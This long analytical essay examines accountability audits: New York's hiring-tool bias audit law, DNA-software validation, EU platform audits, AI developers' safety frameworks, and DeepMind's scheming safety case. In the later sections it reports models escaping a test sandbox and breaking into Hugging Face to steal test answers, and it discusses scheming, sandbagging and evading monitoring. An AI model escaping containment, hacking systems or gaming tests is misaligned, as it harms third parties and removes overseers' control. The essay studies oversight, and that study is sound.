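In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores, sorts or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also warn applicants who live in the city about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But employers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

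### What the auditor computes

When a tool picks which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. The group's *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

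The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but doesn't have to consider age or disability. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Applicants who don't state their sex or race drop out of the calculation, and the auditor only has to report how many there were. Suppose another 20 people in the example left the question blank. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and their impact ratio would be 0.70. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that missing data like this could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule.

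The auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The official rules, published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants in which only one ratio is below 0.8. That ratio is for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced, and the auditor could leave it out. Omitting it is statistically defensible, because one more success would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But the rule is based on a group's share of the data, not its size, so in a pool of 100,000 applicants an auditor could leave out a group of 1,000, which is large enough for a reliable figure.

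For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss discrimination among the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 and all of them are men.

Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. An audit can also skip certain periods, as long as the omission is noted in the summary.

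### What silence means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audit results in the autumn of 2023. The students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers could confirm 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

An employer that has posted nothing may not be breaking the law, so this does not show a compliance rate of about 5%. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a writing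 test. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, but outsiders cannot tell because they cannot see the weights.

The other 373 employers may have had no such tool, never heard of the law, or decided that it didn't apply to them. Some may still have been looking for an auditor, while others may have kept a finished audit private, sent their notices directly to applicants, or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right.

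The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

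Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, even if every figure in them is correct.

### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law during the law's first two years. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.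 Complaints were unlikely to reveal many violations anyway, because applicants who get no notice can't know that software was involved.

The department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Even if half of those were harmless, the department would have missed most of the real problems. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

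The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. One was to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could reveal how much weight a score gets. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that lawyers take the threat of enforcement seriously. A better measure of success would be whether the department starts finding employers that have wrongly declared themselves exempt.

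### A standard that any of five audits could pass

Forensic laboratories have much less freedom to decide that they need no audit. Many American labs use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the DNA evidence supports one explanation, such as that the suspect contributed to the sample, over another. Before using the software in real cases, a lab must test it in a study called an internal validation.

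ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out what these studies must do. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the studies as audits and compares five of them, from four labs, with the standard. All five could pass on a generous reading of the standard, but all fell short of its apparent intent. The gap often came from a single word or phrase in the standard.

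| Wording in the standard | Apparent aim | What a lab could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| "address" accuracy and error rates | Test the software against limits set in advance | Set no limits; Maryland's lab found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and called its performance "as expected" |
| "consider" wrong estimates of how many people's DNA is in a sample | Learn how analysts' mistakes affect the results | Give the software the correct number, as two labs did |
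| "sufficient" studies | Repeat tests enough to trust the results | Test the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample |
| "limitations", never defined | Say which kinds of sample the software should not handle | Set no such restrictions, as in all five audits |

The second row matters because analysts often get the number wrong. In one of the New York City lab's audits, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and this led to some of the software's errors. The standard requires labs to evaluate such inputs and, separately, to address accuracy, but it doesn't require them to measure how the inputs affect accuracy.

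Defendants can be hurt when a lab doesn't set a validated range for its DNA tests. Federal judges have excluded DNA results in at least two cases because the samples lay outside the lab's validated range, and a defense lawyer cannot easily make that argument if the lab never set one. In another case, a federal court counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the evidence.

Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, and a real assessor might be stricter. Only Maryland claimed that its audit followed ASB 018, and three of the other audits predate the standard. Five reports, all on the same program, are also a small sample when about 90 American labs use it. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software. The study therefore shows what the wording permits, not that labs set out to exploit it. But if audits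 from before 2020 could already pass, the standard didn't require those labs to improve.

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. The charge applies only if the audit is weak and somebody trusts it. A judge may trust a weak audit in court. It is less clear that the charge applies to New York's hiring audits, because hardly any job seekers find them. Still, Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage that wrongly said the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

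### Europe's list of platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so, unlike in New York, anyone can tell that a listed company has broken the law if it never publishes an audit report.

Under the European law, the auditor must reach a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. Breaking the law can cost the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it with those responsible and impose a sanction. The European law provides for all three.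 New York's Local Law 144 lets the city fine an employer for a missing audit but sets no penalty for a bad result.

The first European reports came out in late 2024, and several included negative findings. Auditors chosen and paid by the platforms were evidently willing to fail them on some points. Whether the audits changed anything is less clear. The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. But it had opened that investigation in 2023, before any of the audits existed.

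The act's own wording is also vague. Platforms must "diligently" assess the risks they pose to society and take "reasonable" measures against them. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a careful risk assessment without learning whether the risks fell.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but lets the software's makers assess their own compliance. It has less of a record to judge. Its requirements for such software were originally due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

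### Can a weak audit law get better?

Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but think it has had some benefits. It makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law also created work for auditors, who have learned where its tests are inadequate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to run the required tests and problems they found in those tests. The firm sells audits, so it has an interest in broader ones, but it also has experience applying the rules.

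The Comptroller's report is the best evidence for this view. Employers had to post their audits, so a second body could read them and find out how much the city had missed.

Past audits are easily lost, though. The city keeps no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one. Researchers have had to save copies themselves. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository and rules that cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results.

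A profession that grows up around an easy test may also come to defend it. ASB 018 fit what labs were already doing and gave them a new credential to cite in court. Weak rules are more likely to improve if they set a date for review and specify what evidence the review will use. Without such a review, the people who know the rules best will mostly be those who have learned to pass the test.

### Standard, auditor or enforcement?

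New York's audits are not pure ritual, because the ratios come from data about applicants and can turn out badly. But nobody has to act on a bad ratio, and an employer that expects one can often avoid publishing it.

Most of this is the fault of the standard. Even a perfect auditor would compare scores with the median, could ignore age, and would never see a tool whose owner had declared it exempt. The vague wording of ASB 018 is a similar failure, but the labs share the blame for their audits. Two of the four labs tested the software with their analysts' own estimates of the number of contributors, so the other two could have done the same.

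Enforcement was a separate failure. The Comptroller found problems in documents that the city had already reviewed, and better rules would not have helped a department that overlooked those problems.

Much less is known about the auditors in New York. One published audit gave no impact ratios for race, although the rules require them. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the figures in the other audits were accurate. The city could find out cheaply by giving a second auditor the same applicant data and seeing whether the ratios match.

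## Do AI developers follow their safety frameworks when it is costly?

New York's hiring law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Frontier AI developers have had even more freedom, because each company wrote its own safety framework, tests its own models and judges the results. A framework is easy to follow while no model is near one of its thresholds. A company's commitment is tested when the framework conflicts with something the company wants, such as releasing a model before a rival does.

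The company can then follow the framework anyway, reinterpret the text so that the awkward rule does not apply, rewrite the rule before it takes effect, or breach it. Developers did all four in 2025 and 2026, although they and their critics seldom agreed on which one they were doing.

### xAI and the 50% limit

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

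xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher mentions no such exemption in the framework, and argues that a dishonest model is more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models do. On this account, xAI breached its rule.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. The company may have made the model more honest because of the limit, in which case the rule did some good. But auditors in Gujarat also reported a great many readings just below the legal limit, and a score one point under the line says little about how safe a model is. The number's main advantage was that outsiders could see when xAI had exceeded it. Most frameworks rely on words, which leave more room for argument.

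### OpenAI and Google read their rules narrowly

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating requires safeguards against misalignment before the company's staff use the model on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and if it is good at hacking, it might get around the company's monitoring.

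OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the safeguards report that its framework calls for. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

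The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating a new California law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears next to the High cyber rating, but in a column that explains the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI also included "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it could make about a misaligned model in a safeguards report. So even if autonomy was the deciding question, the company was apparently meant to argue the point in a report for its safety group to assess.

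That argument would have been hard to make. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. US government testers with early access found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It rated the model High on cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

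Google faced a similar complaint a week later. It promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that extra evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

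Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation, a week after the Deep Think update. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. The two scores make the change look larger than it was, since a mode that reasons for longer would beat the ordinary model anyway. If Google ran the extra evaluations before the launch, it may have fulfilled the purpose of its framework, but outsiders had only a spokesperson's statement that it ran them.

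### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that drops this commitment.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of the stronger measures is security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model.

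Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue either that the risk was low or that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to impose the same rules on everyone. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

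These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful company pauses and its competitors do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing the rule before it had to follow it.

Many outsiders considered this a broken promise, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. But he conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression the company was binding itself.

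The warning did exist, but in a footnote, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also point out that Anthropic dropped a nearer threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached that threshold, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

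They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the commitment and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the danger. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying, similarly, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

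When a company checks itself and a finding of "dangerous" would stop its most valuable project, the people making that judgment have a strong reason to find otherwise. Anthropic has weakened that reason by reducing the consequences of the finding. It now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it could report that a risk was too high and carry on. In Gujarat, factories faced the same consequences as before but could no longer choose their auditors, a change that a company cannot make alone.

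Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. In these situations, a delay is least likely to let a less careful rival get ahead. The promise largely leaves out close races, where the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

The older policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its most capable models, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop them and describes the cost as reasonable. But in the same month, when it first had to meet the security standard that came with these safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by employees contributed little to the risks in question.

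### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

The Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level above High. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Several critics said the two models had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not answer when Nolan (2026) asked whether they had for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold mentions flaws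 "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used may not have been severe enough. A model also meets the framework's Critical threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. This second criterion does not depend on severity, but people could argue about how new the attack was or how well defended Hugging Face was.

OpenAI had rated Sol as High and kept that rating. It gave a different rating to its next model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. The main events took less than a month.

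| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
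| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays". The company also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff must now pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

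This is the best evidence that a developer will bear a real cost. OpenAI also gave Astra a rating against its own commercial interest, based on tests that could have come out differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it probably began before August 7, when OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical. The break-in at Hugging Face, which embarrassed the company and exposed a hole in its security, may have been enough to prompt the pause. The pause was also partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic, whose models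 had also gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI had met a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision. It then judged for itself that the new safeguards were sufficient, and released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning.

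OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it had also paused access to a model built for long tasks, after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The August and September pauses in training each lasted two weeks or less, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if making a model safe took a year while its competitors carried on.

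### How typical are these episodes?

The Midas Project investigates suspected violations, and companies publicize their own sacrifices. Nobody keeps a list of the times a company quietly delayed a model or ignored a rule, so the publicly known cases cannot show how often developers comply.

The broadest outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its seven reviewers, most of them academics, included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing the individual ones.

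| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, received grades between D- and F for their frameworks. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, which suggests that Anthropic's rewrite was part of a wider retreat. The companies were also publishing fuller frameworks, but the index describes these as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

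The reviewers judged evidence collected up to June 3, so their grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or OpenAI's pauses. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, whose lawyer criticized OpenAI in both of its disputes. These ties matter more for the grades, which depend on judgment, than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new documents. A good framework grade also does not mean that a company keeps its promises, since Anthropic got the highest one a few months after dropping its pause commitment.

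### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar duties on companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Under both the California law and the EU code, companies still write most of the rules they have to follow.

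California's fines are small compared with OpenAI's value. Gallagher puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and the company's value at $730 billion. Two weeks without training would probably cost OpenAI far more than the maximum fine. A public finding that the company had misled people about safety could also do more damage than the fine.

The law also changes which of the four options is least burdensome. It punishes companies for breaching their frameworks and makes strained readings of them risky, but it lets companies revise them as long as they explain the changes. This gives companies a new reason to remove specific promises from the legal document or never include them. Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

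Anthropic avoided turning its Responsible Scaling Policy into a legal document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. Anthropic says that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and that it wants its main policy to stay focused on the worst dangers. This is a fair reason for having two documents, but it does not explain why the legal one should commit the company to less.

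### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI did much the same on May 28, 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required. Comparing the two frameworks shows how OpenAI's promises changed in the legal document.

| Issue | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
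|---|---|---|
| A model at the top cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels; no explicit duty to halt development |
| Internal use of a model at the level below | Safeguards against misalignment, if use is on a large scale | "Appropriate" measures; covers internal use only in some cases |
| Manipulation of people | Removed from the framework | Covered, but with no defined levels of risk |
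| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, on three conditions | No such exception |
| Review of the framework | No fixed schedule for reviewing the dangers it tracks | At least once every 12 months |

The legal document is vaguer about what OpenAI must do when a model is dangerous. Different terminology does not explain the missing duty to halt, because both documents define the top cyber level in almost the same words.

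The procedural requirements are firmer. OpenAI must publicly explain important changes within 30 days and decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to correct this. The law also seems to have widened the range of dangers OpenAI covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The document written for regulators covers manipulation again, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

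Two companies are too few to show that legal duties always have this effect, and OpenAI also had non-legal reasons to stop training in August. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, still treats the voluntary framework as binding, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework". Lehane also conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

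The split matters most for enforcement. In February, the Midas Project could argue that OpenAI had broken California law by departing from the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that counts under SB 53, and that document does not contain the sentence at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The state would have a harder case if the same dispute arose today, though it might still be able to act against a misleading statement.

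California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. When Nolan asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint in February, the office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. This answer does not show whether the office had found nothing wrong, was still investigating, or had never started.

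## Can AI safety cases and outside reviews test more than the paperwork?

Even when a developer follows its safety framework, someone must still argue that a particular model is safe enough to use. Anthropic publishes such arguments as "risk reports". OpenAI has turned to safety cases, the format that failed on the Nimrod. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release.

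An outsider can criticize a written argument with only a copy of it, but needs access to the company to check whether the evidence is sound and whether anyone used the argument to make a decision.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on "scheming" for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm even if it had them.

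The argument depends on two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed. *Situational awareness* is a model's understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

| Part of the case | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended aims | The two branches |
| Branch 1 | Such harm takes both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness | Published research and a comparison with human employees |
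| Branch 2 | The model lacks at least one of these abilities | Tests on tasks that stand in for real sabotage |

The logic holds in outline, and Branch 2 has a useful safety margin because it holds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose the tests leave a one in ten chance that the model has enough stealth and a one in ten chance that it has enough awareness. If the two possibilities are independent, the chance that it has both is one in a hundred.

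Branch 1 has no such margin. If it also has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that the argument fails somewhere rises from 1% to about 11%. The two errors in Branch 2 also may not be independent, because a model that recognized the tests and deliberately did badly (sandbagging) could look incapable on both.

### Six reviewers and a published paper

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

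The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had described incidents that "significantly harm humanity" but left it to society to decide which harms were severe. So the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory that might make it more capable.

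They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. This matters because a safety case, unlike a research paper, is ceremonial if it changes no decision, however good its reasoning.

The reviewers' most important criticism was of Branch 1, where DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight had prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to sabotage it. DeepMind labeled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modeling or worked examples and called the reasoning an "intuitive analogy". They also doubted the analogy, because AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once.

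Software can cause serious damage without stealth if it has access to an important system and ordinary controls fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

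Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's exceeds it. The CrowdStrike update therefore contradicts DeepMind's premise that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its safety case is about deliberate harm, but a saboteur who disguised an attack as a routine update might have passed the same controls.

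For Branch 2, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. This is close to asking whether a verdict depends on the facts. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model), which would have produced the same low scores.

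None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues examined the argument without running new tests on the model, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They spent part of their time working out hazards and system details that DeepMind might have been able to supply. They do not report that DeepMind changed anything as a result. Still, they exposed a weak premise in four person-months of part-time work, which is more than QinetiQ achieved on the Nimrod.

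### Does the format distort thinking?

Supporters can point to that review as evidence for safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers increasingly need to explain why their systems are safe enough, and that a safety case gives them a way to do it. Making the argument explicit at least lets others challenge it. The reviewers could dispute DeepMind's comparison with human employees because DeepMind had written it down.

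Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, predicted that having to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers. His comment is quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of opinions from January 2026. This is essentially Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. One reader of the Redwood Research blog doubted that the format matters much, because people who avoid writing about extreme dangers in a safety case would probably avoid them in a "risk report" too.

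Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same evidence about a model, including some planted warning signs, and asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report. If Greenblatt is right, the team writing the safety case should mention fewer of the warning signs. Until someone tries this, a sensible precaution is to have other people write the opposing argument. Barrett and colleagues wrote three such "counter-cases", which attacked DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model but not the organization.

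Specialists who want safety cases done properly raise a different objection. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers are supposed to start a safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers mostly write about deployment, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that test flights only confirm this.

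Much of what is missing from AI safety cases is hazard analysis, which means working out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what to do about it. This could lead a developer to change the training so that the model learns less about biological weapons, or to consider beforehand whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Without such steps, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case could become paper safety. In one published template, a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument that the evidence is enough.

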